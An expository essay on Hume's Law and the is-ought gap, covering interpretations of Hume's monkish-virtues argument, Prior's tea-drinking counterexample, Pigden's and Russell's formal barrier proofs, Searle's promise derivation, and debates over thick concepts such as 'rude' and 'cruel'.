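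This fits well with the opening of the next section of the *Treatise*, *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, where Hume concludes that since we cannot discover vice and virtue by reason alone, we must tell them apart by "some impression or sentiment" that they produce in us.

Noncognitivists take the same passage to show that moral judgements are not statements of fact, and they can quote Hume's further remark that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of". If "you ought to obey God" only expresses a feeling or gives a command, no set of facts could entail it. But Hume's comparison of vice with colour counts against this reading, since people have beliefs about colours.

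### The monkish virtues

An example is the best test of MacIntyre's charge that Hume broke his own law. In *Conclusion*, the last section of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume attacked the "monkish virtues", among them celibacy, fasting, self-denial, humility and silence. He said that they neither advance a man's fortune, nor make him more valuable to society or better company, nor help him to enjoy himself, but instead dull his mind, harden his heart and sour his temper. He concluded that we "justly" move them to the list of vices.

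The argument seems to go from fact to value in one step:

- The monkish virtues are mental qualities that are harmful and disagreeable to those who have them and to others.
- Therefore, the monkish virtues are vices.

Qu finds it hard to believe that Hume was only describing how people come to think of these qualities as vices. Many of Hume's readers thought humility a virtue, so he was trying to correct their opinion. He also hoped that his theory would contribute to "the amendment of men's lives". Alternatively, Hume may have been inconsistent, and Davie (1999), in *Hume on Monkish Virtues*, questions whether the attack fits the rest of his philosophy. Baier's view suggests a third answer, since she thinks that "ought" applies only to voluntary actions, and having a sour temper is not one. But Hume ends his paragraph about "ought" by talking of vice and virtue, so he seems to have meant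 the point to cover them too.

W. D. Hudson suggested in 1964 that Hume had left a premise unstated, and Qu defends this solution. The full argument would be:

- The monkish virtues are mental qualities that are harmful and disagreeable to those who have them and to others.
- Whatever mental qualities are harmful and disagreeable to those who have them and to others are vices.
- Therefore, the monkish virtues are vices.

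With this moral premise added, Hume's Law allows the inference. Hume's defenders have a basis for the premise in his own text. He opens the section by saying that personal merit consists entirely of qualities useful or agreeable to oneself or to others, and the premise about vice is the natural counterpart of that claim.

Anyone who thinks Hume banned the inference, whether in logic only or altogether, can therefore accept the longer argument and say that the shorter one leaves something out. MacIntyre would accept the shorter one as it stands. Hunter has to read its conclusion as reporting that Hume disapproves of these qualities. But Hume could have learned this by examining his feelings, and the harm to monks would only explain why he had them. Cohon can say that Hume already knew from feeling what vice is, and was now using what he knew about people's feelings to classify one more group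 of traits. For a noncognitivist, the facts about monks may lead us to disapprove of the monkish virtues, but they do not prove a conclusion. On that reading, it is less clear what Hume meant by "justly", unless he was expressing approval of our disapproval.

Botwinick offers another solution. He thinks Hume's arguments apply psychological laws to particular cases, much as an astronomer applies physical laws to predict an eclipse. If impartial observers disapprove of harmful qualities, and the monkish virtues are harmful, then impartial observers will judge them to be vices. This shows that people will make this judgement, but not that it is correct. Botwinick replies that for Hume a judgement is correct if it comes from sympathy, and the law about impartial observers already includes this. But the claim that sympathy makes a judgement correct looks very much like a moral premise.

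### Is the missing premise a definition?

MacIntyre considered the longer argument and rejected it because he thought the added premise could not be a moral principle and was at best "a kind of compressed definition". If "vice" means a harmful and disagreeable quality, the premise adds nothing to the argument, just as saying that bachelors are unmarried adds nothing to an argument about Fritz. Hume would still be going from fact to value. MacIntyre could have pointed out that Hume calls his account of merit a "delineation or definition".

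Qu answers that Hume discovered the principle by observation. Hume proposed to collect the qualities that people praise and the qualities they blame, and to see what each group had in common. He called this "a question of fact". He wrote that he was as certain of the result as of any truth he had learned by argument. But when he reflected that people had measured the earth and explained the tides and were still disputing the foundation of their duties, he fell back into "diffidence and scepticism". People don't doubt in this way that bachelors are unmarried. As for the word "definition", Qu notes that in Hume's time "define" could mean explaining what a word signifies without giving an exact equivalent.

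A monk might make the same point against MacIntyre. He could admit that fasting makes him gloomy and useless to his neighbours, and still insist that it is a virtue because it pleases God. Hume would say that superstition had misled him, but the monk would not be misusing the word "virtue".

So the premise about harmful qualities is probably not a definition. A better candidate is Hume's statement, in an appendix to the *Enquiry*, that his theory "defines" virtue as whatever quality gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval, and vice as the contrary. Pigden takes this to be true by the meaning of the word, and thinks that Hume needed it before he could investigate which qualities have this effect. Hume's argument against the monks would then be that harmful and disagreeable qualities cause disapproval in a suitable spectator, that the monkish virtues are such qualities, and that a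 vice is by definition whatever causes this disapproval. Every premise is either a fact or a definition. The argument would break the law as Qu understands it, but not as Pigden does, because Pigden's version forbids only deductions by logic alone.

Qu grants that the link between virtue and approval is more plausibly a matter of definition than the link between virtue and usefulness, but he does not think that facts about people are ever enough. If we try to establish what is vicious from facts about how people use the word "vice", we assume that people generally get morality right, and Qu says that this is itself a moral claim. He accepts that such assumptions must end somewhere, perhaps in the claim that a certain feeling is morally relevant, which nobody could infer from anything else. His disagreement with Pigden is therefore about whether Hume thought that being a virtue just is being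 approved of by a suitable spectator, or that approval is how we tell which qualities are virtues, and Hume's texts support both readings.

### The parallel with induction

Earlier in the *Treatise*, Hume asked what entitles us to draw conclusions about unobserved things from observed ones. For example, bread has nourished us so far, and we expect it to nourish us tomorrow. He said that all such reasoning presupposes that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. We can't demonstrate this, because we can conceive of a change in the course of nature, and we can't support it from experience, because any such argument already presupposes it. He concluded that these inferences are not founded on reason.

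Qu thinks the paragraph on "is" and "ought" contains an argument of the same form. There are only two kinds of legitimate argument, demonstrative and probable. If an argument is demonstrative, we cannot conceive that its premises are true and its conclusion false. But we can conceive that humility is not a vice, whatever the facts about monks are. A probable argument needs some resemblance between its premises and its conclusion. For example, "Jill has been donating money" resembles "Jill will donate money" because both are about what Jill does. But an "ought" cannot resemble an "is", because according to Hume it is "entirely different". So neither kind of argument can get from an "is" to an "ought".

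Hume also ended both discussions by inviting his opponents to produce the reasoning they relied on. Qu says that Hume clearly believed there was none in the case of induction. This explains why he might have asked for a reason in the moral case even if he thought nobody could give one.

Hume's principle concerns resemblance between events, and Qu has to stretch it to cover statements. But the conclusion seems right about ordinary induction. A toxicologist infers that a dose was lethal because death followed similar doses in earlier cases. To infer similarly that giving the dose was wrong, she would need earlier cases in which giving such a dose was wrong, and her record of those cases would already contain moral claims. So induction might extend our moral knowledge but could not be its starting point.

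The weakest premise is that "is" and "ought" are entirely different. Hume does not argue for it in the paragraph. Qu suggests that he was relying on his earlier claim that moral judgements move people to act and factual beliefs do not, but admits that this does not show that the two are entirely different. Sturgeon appeals to Hume's comparison between vice and colour. John Locke had thought that a person who knew everything about the tiny parts of an object could still not infer its colour, and Hume may have thought the same about vice.

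If "is" and "ought" are entirely different, we also cannot infer an "is" from an "ought". Yet most people accept that if a doctor ought to save a patient, then she can. Qu sees that his argument rules out this inference too, and concludes that Hume probably did not accept the principle that "ought" implies "can". A reader who finds that principle obvious might conclude instead that "is" and "ought" are not entirely different.

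Suppose, however, that Qu is right about the parallel. Hume kept drawing conclusions from experience after arguing that reason does not support them. He wrote rules for judging causes and effects, so he thought some of these inferences were better than others. We still say that the toxicologist knows what killed the patient, although she cannot prove that nature is uniform. By the same standard, the lack of any argument from facts alone to values does not show that nobody knows that cruelty is a vice, and a sceptic who thinks it does should be equally sceptical of the toxicologist's conclusion.

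But induction has advantages that morality may lack. Everyone expects bread to nourish them, and anyone who consistently expected the opposite would starve. Monks valued humility and silence for centuries without any such correction. To rely on moral feeling as we rely on induction, Hume also needed people's feelings to agree when they looked at a character impartially. He believed they would, because everyone has some concern for humanity and the same things arouse it in everyone, but Qu's parallel doesn't support that belief.

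### Moral knowledge on each reading

If MacIntyre is right, people can learn what they ought to do by finding out what serves their common interests. If Hunter is right, each of us can know that our own moral judgements are true, but Reid's objection about disagreement applies. Cohon's Hume can know that cruelty is a vice because he has felt disapproval of it, and he can extend this knowledge by reasoning. Pigden's Hume can know that cruelty is a vice by finding out what an unbiased person would disapprove of, which is a natural fact.

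Qu and Sturgeon read the paragraph as banning all inference from "is" to "ought". This ban is more demanding, but an intuitionist can accept it. Even Clarke could have accepted it, since he thought we simply see that some actions are unfit. To answer him, Hume needed his earlier arguments about reason and about the oak and the sapling.

The noncognitivist reading is the only one on which there is no moral truth to know, at least in the ordinary sense, and Pigden argues that Hume's Law does not support noncognitivism. If moral judgements are disguised commands, no argument from facts can prove them, because a command is neither true nor false. But if no argument from facts can prove moral judgements, it does not follow that they are disguised commands. A simpler explanation of the law is that, trivial cases aside, we can't deduce a conclusion about something the premises don't mention. We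 can't deduce that a man is celibate from premises that don't mention celibacy, and nobody thinks this shows that "he is celibate" is a disguised command.

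## Prior's tea-drinkers: whether logic separates "is" from "ought"

In a 1960 paper, *The Autonomy of Ethics*, the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior argued that Hume's Law has counterexamples even in elementary logic. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, boils Prior's case down to two arguments. The first is:

- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- Therefore, either tea-drinking is common in England or else all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

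An "either … or" sentence is true whenever one of its halves is true, so the premise guarantees the conclusion. The second argument uses that conclusion as a premise:

- Tea-drinking is not common in England.
- Either tea-drinking is common in England or else all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- Therefore, all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is valid too, because if an "either … or" sentence is true and its first half is false, its second half must be true.

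One of the two arguments derives an "ought" from an "is", whether or not the "either … or" sentence counts as moral. If it does, the first argument derives a moral conclusion from a fact about tea. If it doesn't, the second argument reaches a plainly moral conclusion without a moral premise.

Calling the sentence "mixed" does not help. As Lloyd Humberstone points out in *A Farewell to Fragility* (2024), Hume's Law is meant to rule out deriving a moral conclusion from non-moral premises of any kind. A mixed sentence is still not a moral one, so the second argument would still break the law.

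Someone might question the logic instead. Relevance logicians think that the premises of a valid argument must bear on its conclusion, and many of them reject the form of the second argument. But Humberstone gives a version of Prior's argument that does not use that form. It assumes that if a sentence is not moral, its denial isn't either:

1. The "either … or" sentence is not moral, since otherwise the first argument already breaks the law.
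2. So its denial is not moral: "Tea-drinking is not common in England, and it is not the case that all New Zealanders ought to be shot."
3. This entails "It is not the case that all New Zealanders ought to be shot", so that sentence can't be moral either.
4. So its denial isn't moral. But its denial entails that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is moral.

Every inference in this version is valid in the best-known relevance logics. Defenders of Hume's Law have therefore mostly accepted Prior's logic and tried to restate the law.

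### Moral words that do no work

Pigden's 1989 restatement starts from the observation that Prior's first argument has nothing in particular to do with morality. From the same premise we could conclude that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. Pigden says that an expression occurs vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument if we can replace it with any other expression of the same grammatical type and the argument remains valid. "Ought to be shot" occurs vacuously in the conclusion of Prior's first argument.

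In the second argument, "ought to be shot" does not occur vacuously in the conclusion, because replacing it there with "are hedgehogs" would make the argument invalid. But the expression also appears in a premise. Pigden proved that an expression can occur non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument only if it occurs in the premises, and his version of Hume's Law applies this result to moral expressions. We then need not decide whether the "either … or" sentence is moral in itself, only whether replacing its moral half would make a given argument invalid.

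This seems to capture what Hume's defenders wanted. Suppose a toxicologist deduces from her measurements that either the dose was lethal or giving it was wrong. She has learned nothing about whether giving it was wrong, because the deduction would still be valid if any other sentence replaced "giving it was wrong".

Pigden has to make an exception for logical words, such as "not" and "or", which can appear in a conclusion without appearing in the premises. His proof therefore covers "ought" only if "ought" is not a logical word. Logicians who study deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, treat it as one. In that logic, any premise entails that if children ought to be fed, then it is permissible to feed them. "Permissible" isn't vacuous in this conclusion, since replacing it with "forbidden" makes the inference invalid. Pigden replies that deontic logic is not really logic,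 a term he reserves for the logic of words like "and", "not", "all" and "some".

Gerhard Schurz, another logician, treats "ought" as a logical word and looks at what comes after it. In Prior's first argument, we can replace "be shot" with "be praised" and the argument remains valid, so it doesn't matter what "ought" applies to. Schurz proved that this holds for every valid argument with "ought" in its conclusion but not in its premises. But his proof does not cover logics with principles that link "ought" to "is", such as "ought" implies "can". He also has to start from a list of moral expressions, and people who offer counterexamples to Hume's Law often dispute what belongs on that list.

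### Russell's barriers

Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022), wanted a proof that would allow for deontic logic and need no such list. She compares Hume's Law with four less controversial claims, and calls all five "barriers". We can't deduce a general conclusion from particular premises, a conclusion about the future from premises about the past and present, or how things must be from how they are. We also can't deduce a sentence that depends on who is speaking or where, such as "I will be arrested", from sentences that don't, such as "the suspect will be arrested".

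Prior's trick works against the other barriers too. Pigden gives the example of G. E. Moore, who belonged to a Cambridge society called the Apostles. If Moore was an Apostle, it follows that either Moore was an Apostle or all the Cambridge spies were. Nobody would conclude from this that we can deduce facts about all the spies from a fact about Moore.

According to Russell, we believe in these barriers because a change could make the conclusion false while leaving the premises true. Suppose the only Cambridge spies were Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, who both fled to Russia. Then the claim that all the Cambridge spies fled to Russia would be true. If we add Anthony Blunt, who stayed in Britain, this general claim becomes false, but it is still true that Burgess and Maclean fled.

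A sentence whose truth does not depend on who is speaking can sometimes entail one whose truth does. "Everyone is mortal" entails "I am mortal", because if everyone is mortal, "I am mortal" is true whoever says it. Russell builds exceptions of this kind into her theorem.

To state it, she uses the notion of a model, which is a specification of how things are, complete enough to settle whether each sentence of a language is true. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every model in which all its premises are true. Let R be some way of changing one model into another, such as adding people or changing the speaker. A sentence is R-breakable if it is true in at least one model that R can change into a model in which it is false. Otherwise it is R-preserved, and the same definitions apply to a set of sentences taken together. The theorem is:

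> If a set of premises is R-preserved and a conclusion is R-breakable, the premises do not entail the conclusion, unless the conclusion is true in every model that R can produce from a model in which the premises are true.

To prove this, suppose the exception does not apply. Then there is a model in which the premises are true, and R can change it into one in which the conclusion is false. The premises are R-preserved, so they are still true after the change. The changed model has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

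For Hume's Law, each model contains a set of possible worlds. One is the actual world, and at least one is what Russell calls "superb", meaning that everything in it is as it ought to be. "It ought to be that children are fed" is true if children are fed in every superb world. R changes only which worlds are superb. A sentence is normative if such a change can turn it from true to false, and descriptive if not.

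Three worlds are enough to test Prior's arguments. In world A, tea-drinking is common in England and nobody shoots any New Zealanders. World B is the same except that tea-drinking is rare. In world C, tea-drinking is common and someone has shot all the New Zealanders. The four models in the table differ in which world is actual and which is superb.

| Actual world | Superb world | "Tea-drinking is common in England" | "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" | Prior's "either … or" sentence |
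|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | true | true | true |
| A | A | true | false | true |
| B | C | false | true | true |
| B | A | false | false | false |

The first two rows share all their non-moral facts, and so do the last two. Within each pair, the sentence about tea has the same truth-value in both rows, while the sentence about what ought to happen changes truth-value. The sentence about tea is therefore descriptive, and the sentence about what ought to happen is normative. The second row also shows that the fact about tea does not entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

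Prior's "either … or" sentence is normative, because it goes from true to false between the third row and the fourth. So his first argument derives a normative conclusion from a descriptive premise, but it falls under the exception. As long as tea-drinking is common, the conclusion is true whichever worlds are superb, as in the first two rows. The second argument is not a counterexample, because one of its premises is normative.

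The same answer applies to an objection that George Mavrodes raised in 1964. If "ought" implies "can", then from the fact that a doctor cannot save her patient, it follows that it is not true that she ought to save him. In a model where she can't save him, she doesn't save him in any possible world, and so she doesn't in any superb one. The conclusion is therefore true whichever worlds we choose as the superb ones.

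Russell added the exception after criticism of an earlier theorem, which Russell and Restall (2010), in *Barriers to Implication*, had applied to four of the five barriers. They counted a sentence as normative only if, in every model where it is true, changing which worlds are superb could make it false. Prior's sentence fails that test because no such change can make it false starting from the first row. It was therefore neither normative nor descriptive, and the theorem did not apply to it. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, also objected that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". Russell now accepts that inference in her deontic logic, since what happens in every possible world happens in every superb one, and treats it as an exception.

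### Valid arguments and true premises

The table also suggests a simpler reply to Prior. His two arguments cannot both have true premises, because the first assumes that tea-drinking is common in England and the second assumes the opposite. It is common, so we can learn from the first argument that the "either … or" sentence is true, but we can't then use that sentence to learn that New Zealanders ought to be shot, because the second argument has a false premise.

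Toomas Karmo developed this reply in 1988. As Humberstone explains, Karmo counted a sentence as moral in a particular world if its truth there depends on which ethical standard is correct. Prior's sentence is true on any standard in a world where tea-drinking is common, so it is not moral there, but it is moral in a world where tea-drinking is rare. Karmo concluded that if the premises of a valid argument are all true and nonmoral in a world, its conclusion is nonmoral there too. If we change the standard, the premises remain true, and since the argument is valid, so does the conclusion.

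Karmo also considered an argument that looks more like how people actually come by moral beliefs: everything Alfie says is true, and Alfie says that everyone ought to be sincere, so everyone ought to be sincere. Although neither premise looks moral, the first one is, given what Alfie has said, because it becomes false if we switch to a moral standard that does not require sincerity. So someone who wants to learn morals from Alfie first needs a reason to trust him about morals.

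Russell rejects Karmo's definition because she thinks whether a sentence is moral depends on its meaning, which doesn't vary with how much tea the English drink. She has a point about meaning, but Karmo's definition may be more useful for the question of moral knowledge, since a deduction gives us knowledge only if its premises are true.

### Objections to the proof

Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023) contains essentially the same theorem as her paper. In his critical notice of the book, Humberstone worries that the theorem's "unless" clause is too permissive. He compares it to a promise by the organiser of an outdoor art show in England in April that everything will go to plan unless it rains. The theorem would equally well establish a barrier between "everything" and "something". "Everything is blue" remains true if we remove things from a model, but "something is blue" can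 become false if we remove all the blue things. By the theorem, then, "everything is blue" does not entail "something is blue" unless something is blue in every model we can get by removing things from a model where everything is blue. That condition always holds, since a model must contain at least one thing. So the theorem establishes a barrier that nobody believes in, with an exception for the most obvious inference across it.

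A defender of Russell can answer by specifying which ethical conclusions the exception allows. Humberstone notes that the theorem remains true without the condition that the conclusion be breakable, as a reader for Russell's publisher had pointed out. The theorem is then that whatever follows from descriptive premises is true, given those premises, no matter which worlds are superb. So people who agree on the facts but disagree about which worlds are superb can't settle their disagreement by deduction from the facts. This is close to what most people mean by Hume's Law, even though the "everything" and "something" version is useless.

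Still, some of the exceptions matter in practice. A doctor on trial for letting a patient die could argue that she had no duty to save him because she couldn't. Her argument is valid in Russell's logic only because every superb world must be a possible one. Those who regard "ought implies can" as a moral principle might say that the logic already contains a moral premise, while those who think it follows from the meaning of "ought" will say that the doctor has drawn a small but real moral conclusion from a fact.

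Humberstone also objects that Russell classifies sets of premises as a whole, whereas Prior's challenge was about classifying individual sentences. He thinks this changes the thesis Prior was attacking. But if changing which worlds are superb can't make any of the premises false, it can't make the set false either. So the theorem still applies to arguments whose premises are each descriptive, which is the case Prior cared about.

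Pigden's review of the book, published in November 2025, is much warmer, even though Russell criticises his proof. He calls the book brilliant and says it solves the technical problems with her earlier theorem. He says he has criticisms but is holding them back until more philosophers have read it. He uses his conclusion to warn readers not to conclude too much from the theorem.

### Hedgehogs and water

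If Russell or Pigden is right, ethics is logically autonomous, meaning that, apart from the exceptions, we can't deduce moral conclusions from non-moral premises by logic alone. Philosophers often confuse this with two stronger claims. One is that ethics is semantically autonomous, meaning that we can't deduce moral conclusions from non-moral premises even with the help of definitions. The other is that ethics is metaphysically autonomous, meaning that moral facts are not natural facts.

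Pigden pointed out that no conclusion about hedgehogs follows by logic from premises that never mention them, unless "hedgehog" is vacuous in the conclusion. Hedgehogs are therefore logically autonomous too, yet they are ordinary animals that zoologists know a good deal about. If wrongness is logically autonomous in the same way, it does not follow that wrongness is non-natural or that nobody can know which acts are wrong.

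If "hedgehog" just meant a certain kind of small spiny mammal, we could use that definition to deduce that there is a hedgehog in the garden from a description of the animal there. But "there is H2O in the glass" does not logically entail "there is water in the glass", and for centuries people who knew what "water" meant could not have inferred one from the other by reflecting on its meaning. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O. Facts about water are therefore logically and semantically autonomous from facts about hydrogen and oxygen, but not metaphysically autonomous, because water is nothing over and above H2O.

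Ethical naturalists can likewise say that being wrong may be the same thing as having some complicated natural property, even though no definition of "wrong" mentions that property. The comparison with water doesn't show that they are right, because chemists began with samples that everyone agreed were water, whereas people disagree about which acts are wrong. But naturalists can hold this view and still accept every step of Russell's proof.

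Most moral philosophers also believe that moral facts supervene on non-moral ones. If two injections were alike in every non-moral respect, including what the doctors intended and what the patients wanted, one could not be wrong and the other right. Pigden thinks this is consistent with the table, even though its first two rows agree on all the non-moral facts and differ on what ought to happen. Even if it is necessarily true that acts with certain natural features are wrong, it is not a truth of logic. The rows show what logic leaves open, and logic also leaves open that the glass contains H2O but no water, although that could never happen.

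The barrier also doesn't support noncognitivism. Pigden points out that we can't deduce claims about the future from claims about the past for essentially the same reason, and nobody infers from this that claims about the future are neither true nor false. Some philosophers doubt that claims about the future are already true, but for other reasons.

A sceptic who argues from Hume's Law to moral scepticism needs the further premise that we can know moral truths only by deducing them from non-moral ones. But we don't require the toxicologist to deduce her conclusions, and people first learned about hedgehogs by seeing them, not by deducing their existence from premises about other things.

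The sceptic would do better to say that nothing in morality corresponds to seeing a hedgehog. On this view, no observation, feeling or act of understanding gives us any moral knowledge to begin with. Hume's Law is then a serious problem for moral knowledge, because we cannot make up for this by deducing moral truths from the facts we observe. Clarke would reply that the understanding supplies such knowledge, and Hutcheson that the moral sense does. The sceptic would also have to show that nothing besides logic can take us from facts to values. That means ruling out discoveries like the one about water, and also the meanings of words such as "promise" and "cruel", which some philosophers think can take us from what people did to what they ought to do or how badly they behaved.

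## A promise and a cruel act: facts that seem to carry values

John Searle, an American philosopher of language, thought that anyone who knows Jones has said "I promise" to Smith can work out what Jones ought to do. In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, Searle (1964) set out the derivation in five statements, adding premises where a step was not valid without them.

| Statement | What Searle adds to reach it |
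|---|---|
| 1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars." | Nothing, since this is the starting point. |
| 2. Jones promised to pay. | In certain conditions, anyone who says those words makes that promise, and the conditions held. |
| 3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay. | To promise is, by definition, to place oneself under an obligation. |
| 4. Jones is under an obligation to pay. | Whoever places himself under an obligation is under one, other things being equal, and other things are equal. |
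| 5. Jones ought to pay. | One ought to do what one is under an obligation to do, other things being equal, and again they are. |

The conditions are that both men speak English, that Jones is serious and knows what he is doing, that he is not drugged, hypnotised or acting in a play, and so on. Searle thought we could check these conditions by ordinary observation. He claimed that his other premises were also ordinary facts, reports of how English speakers use words, or tautologies, and that he had therefore relied on no value judgement. Yet he concluded that Jones ought to pay, whether or not Jones wants Smith to trust him.

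The phrase "other things being equal" might seem to depend on a value judgement. Smith may release Jones from the obligation, or Jones may need the money to keep an earlier promise, in which case someone has to judge which promise matters more. Searle replied that such a judgement is necessary only when somebody has a reason why Jones should not pay, and often nobody does. He added that the phrase could become part of the conclusion. This second reply seems right, because "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" is still an "ought", and a defender of Hume's Law can't accept that it follows from facts alone.

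Searle explained how a fact could have this consequence by distinguishing brute facts from institutional ones. Brute facts, such as the height of a mountain, would hold without human institutions. Institutional facts hold only because people accept certain rules. A piece of printed paper is a five-dollar bill only where people accept it as money. Such rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C", and Searle, in *Constitutive Rules*, contrasts them with rules that regulate something people already do. People could drive without a speed limit, but nobody could checkmate anyone without the rules of chess. Similarly, Jones could make a promise only because there is a rule that saying certain words in certain conditions counts as taking on an obligation.

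### Whether the rules bind anyone

In *The Promising Game*, R. M. Hare (1964) objected that accepting this rule is not like accepting a definition. He argued that anyone who accepts the institution of promising is already committed to a moral principle, roughly that people who say "I promise" in the right conditions ought to do what they said they would do.

Flew (1964), in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, made a similar objection. He distinguished giving a detached report of what a group means by a word from using the word as someone who takes part in the group's practices. An atheist can agree with believers about all the plain facts that make a man an infidel, but she will say only that he is what believers call an infidel, because she does not condemn him for it. Flew thought that someone could likewise say only that Jones had done "what they call promising". He admitted that this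 would be perverse, since no tolerable society could manage without promises. But to say without reservation that Jones promised is to accept the institution, and no fact about Jones's words requires anyone to do that.

Searle had foreseen something like this. He imagined an anthropologist who studies English speakers and concludes only that, according to them, Jones ought to pay. Searle agreed that the anthropologist had not derived a value from a fact, but said that his own argument was different because it used the words in their ordinary sense. He also said that we can ask from outside the institution of promising whether people ought to have it at all. Within it, he thought, asking whether one ought to keep promises is as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides. A defender of Searle could add that using any word commits us to what follows from it. Whoever calls Jones a bachelor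 must agree that he is unmarried, and nobody thinks that this requires a value judgement.

Duelling is a problem for this answer. Among officers who accepted the code of honour, saying certain words to a man counted as challenging him, and a man who was challenged had an obligation to fight. By Searle's steps, we can derive from the words and the code that he ought to fight, other things being equal. Most people today know what a challenge was but would deny this conclusion, because they don't think the code could give anyone a reason to shoot at someone. If Searle answers that the man ought to fight only by the rules of duelling, a critic can reply that Jones ought to pay only by the rules of promising.

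Leo Zaibert and Barry Smith make this criticism in *The Varieties of Normativity*, arguing that the derivation only explains what "promise" means and that the obligation it yields is not a moral one. Searle accepted that whether the institution of promising is good or evil is a further question. He could still insist that Jones ought to pay whether or not Jones wants to. But the rule that bishops move diagonally doesn't depend on what anyone wants either, and nobody does wrong by moving a bishop sideways outside a game.

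Searle's later work makes the derivation harder to defend. Tsohatzidis (2020), in *Searle's derivation of promissory obligation*, points out that Searle came to think that every institutional fact brings rights or obligations with it. If so, "Jones promised" is already an evaluative statement. So is "Jones uttered an English sentence", because it is an institutional fact that certain sounds make up an English sentence. Searle had said in 1964 that he could start from the bare sounds, but on his later view, counting those sounds as a sentence already introduces values.

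We may well know that Jones ought to pay Smith. But the derivation gives this knowledge only to people who already think that promises are binding, and it doesn't explain how they know that.

### "Rude" and "cruel"

The British philosopher Philippa Foot had offered a shorter argument from facts to values in 1958. Suppose a man's remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Foot thought that nobody could accept this fact and consistently deny that the remark was rude. But calling a remark rude condemns it, so an evaluation seems to follow from a fact because of what "rude" means.

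Rudeness is a thick concept, one that seems to describe and evaluate at once. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term in 1985, contrasted thick concepts with thin ones, such as good and wrong, which convey little about a thing apart from its value.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Hare answered Foot with a parallel argument about an ethnic insult. If "rude" follows from a description, then the insult should follow from a description of someone's nationality, and anyone who accepted the description would have to despise that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* makes the same point with "lewd". A woman who sees nothing wrong with overt sexual displays can agree that a dance was overtly sexual without condemning it. Hare thought she could use a neutral expression instead, or say "lewd" in a tone that showed she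 meant only the description.

Foot answered that someone who insists on calling a prune a "dried plum" is still eating a prune. Likewise, the dance may be lewd even if the woman never calls it that. But if it is, then "lewd" cannot mean that the dance was in any way bad, or her opponents could prove that it was bad from the word's definition. Foot's argument has the same difficulty with "rude". Either the word includes a judgement that the remark was bad, which a person could refuse to make while accepting the facts, or it doesn't, and deriving it from the facts doesn't break Hume's Law.

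The American philosopher Hilary Putnam used the example of "cruel", a word few people object to. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004), he imagines being asked what sort of person his child's teacher is. If he answers that the teacher is very cruel, he has criticised him both as a teacher and as a man, and can't simply add that the teacher is very good at his job. But a historian can also use the word to state a fact, by writing that the cruelties of a regime provoked rebellions.

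Putnam thought that empiricists had overlooked words like "cruel" because their notion of a fact was too narrow. For Hume, a fact was something we can have a sense impression of. Carnap at first wanted to define every factual term using words for what we observe, such as "blue" and "hot". Later he also admitted words such as "electron", because they help scientists predict what they will observe. "Cruel" fits into neither group. There is no simple test for cruelty as there is for heat, and historians don't postulate cruelty to predict what they will observe. Putnam pointed out that the same is true of "irritated" and "delighted", yet it is surely a fact that people are sometimes irritated.

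Hare sometimes claimed that "rude" isn't an evaluative word. He described a boy who hit a classmate for spitting in his face. When the teacher said hitting him was rude, the boy grinned and agreed. Hare took this to show that one can call an act rude without thinking worse of it. But as Putnam says, the boy may have thought that rudeness is bad and that this time the other boy deserved it.

### Whether an outsider could use the word

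Hare's other strategy was to split a thick concept into a description and an attitude. On this account, someone who calls an act cruel might be saying that it causes deep suffering and also expressing disapproval. Putnam objected that no such description fits. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain but weren't usually being cruel. And a man who corrupts a talented young person to ruin her gifts may be extremely cruel, even if she never feels any obvious pain.

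John McDowell and Williams gave a general reason to think that no better description will work. If a neutral description settled what a word applied to, an outsider could learn the description and use the word correctly in new cases without understanding why anyone cared about it. But suppose a community shows the clothes, remarks and friendships it calls unchaste to someone who can't see why anybody would value chastity. He might memorise the list, but he would have little idea what to add to it. Williams thought an anthropologist need not share the community's values to use the word, but must grasp their point in imagination. Similarly, a person who thinks "brave" just means "willing to risk life and limb" can't tell bravery from foolhardiness.

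The outsider would plausibly go wrong, but this may be because nobody has found the right description. Just as water turned out to be H2O, cruel acts might turn out to share some natural feature that nobody has yet identified. To rule this out, McDowell needs the stronger claim that cruel acts have nothing in common that unites them apart from their cruelty. Philosophers' failure to define "cruel" is only weak evidence for that claim.

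Even if the outsider always went wrong, description and evaluation could still be separable. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggest that a courageous act is, roughly, one in which someone accepts a risk of harm for the sake of goods that outweigh it, and which is good for that reason. An outsider can't apply this account without knowing which goods are worth the risk. But its evaluative part uses only the ordinary notion of good, which can be separated from the description of taking risks.

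Simon Blackburn also separates the attitude from the description, but he can agree that outsiders would misapply such words, because he thinks people's attitudes influence what they apply them to. On his view, these are ordinary descriptive words that people load with their attitudes, and there are no thick concepts in Williams's sense.

Pekka Väyrynen thinks that speakers convey an evaluation when they use such words, but that it is not part of what the words mean. Similarly, someone who says "some of the students passed" usually conveys that not all did, though the sentence doesn't mean that. Väyrynen's *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination* contrasts this with the standard view that the evaluation is as much a part of the meaning as the description. The woman at the dance is a good example for Väyrynen's view. She won't say that the dance was lewd, but she won't want to say that it wasn't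 either, because both answers seem to assume that lewdness is something to worry about. If "lewd" meant partly "bad", she could reject the evaluation simply by denying that the dance was lewd.

"Cruel" is a harder case for Väyrynen. "Some of the students passed, and in fact all of them did" is acceptable, but "it was cruel, but not bad in any way" sounds like a contradiction. He can reply that the second sentence sounds strange only because hardly anyone thinks cruelty can be harmless. He may be right, but then speakers can't easily distinguish what a word means from what everyone believes about the things it applies to, so neither side can rely on how such sentences sound.

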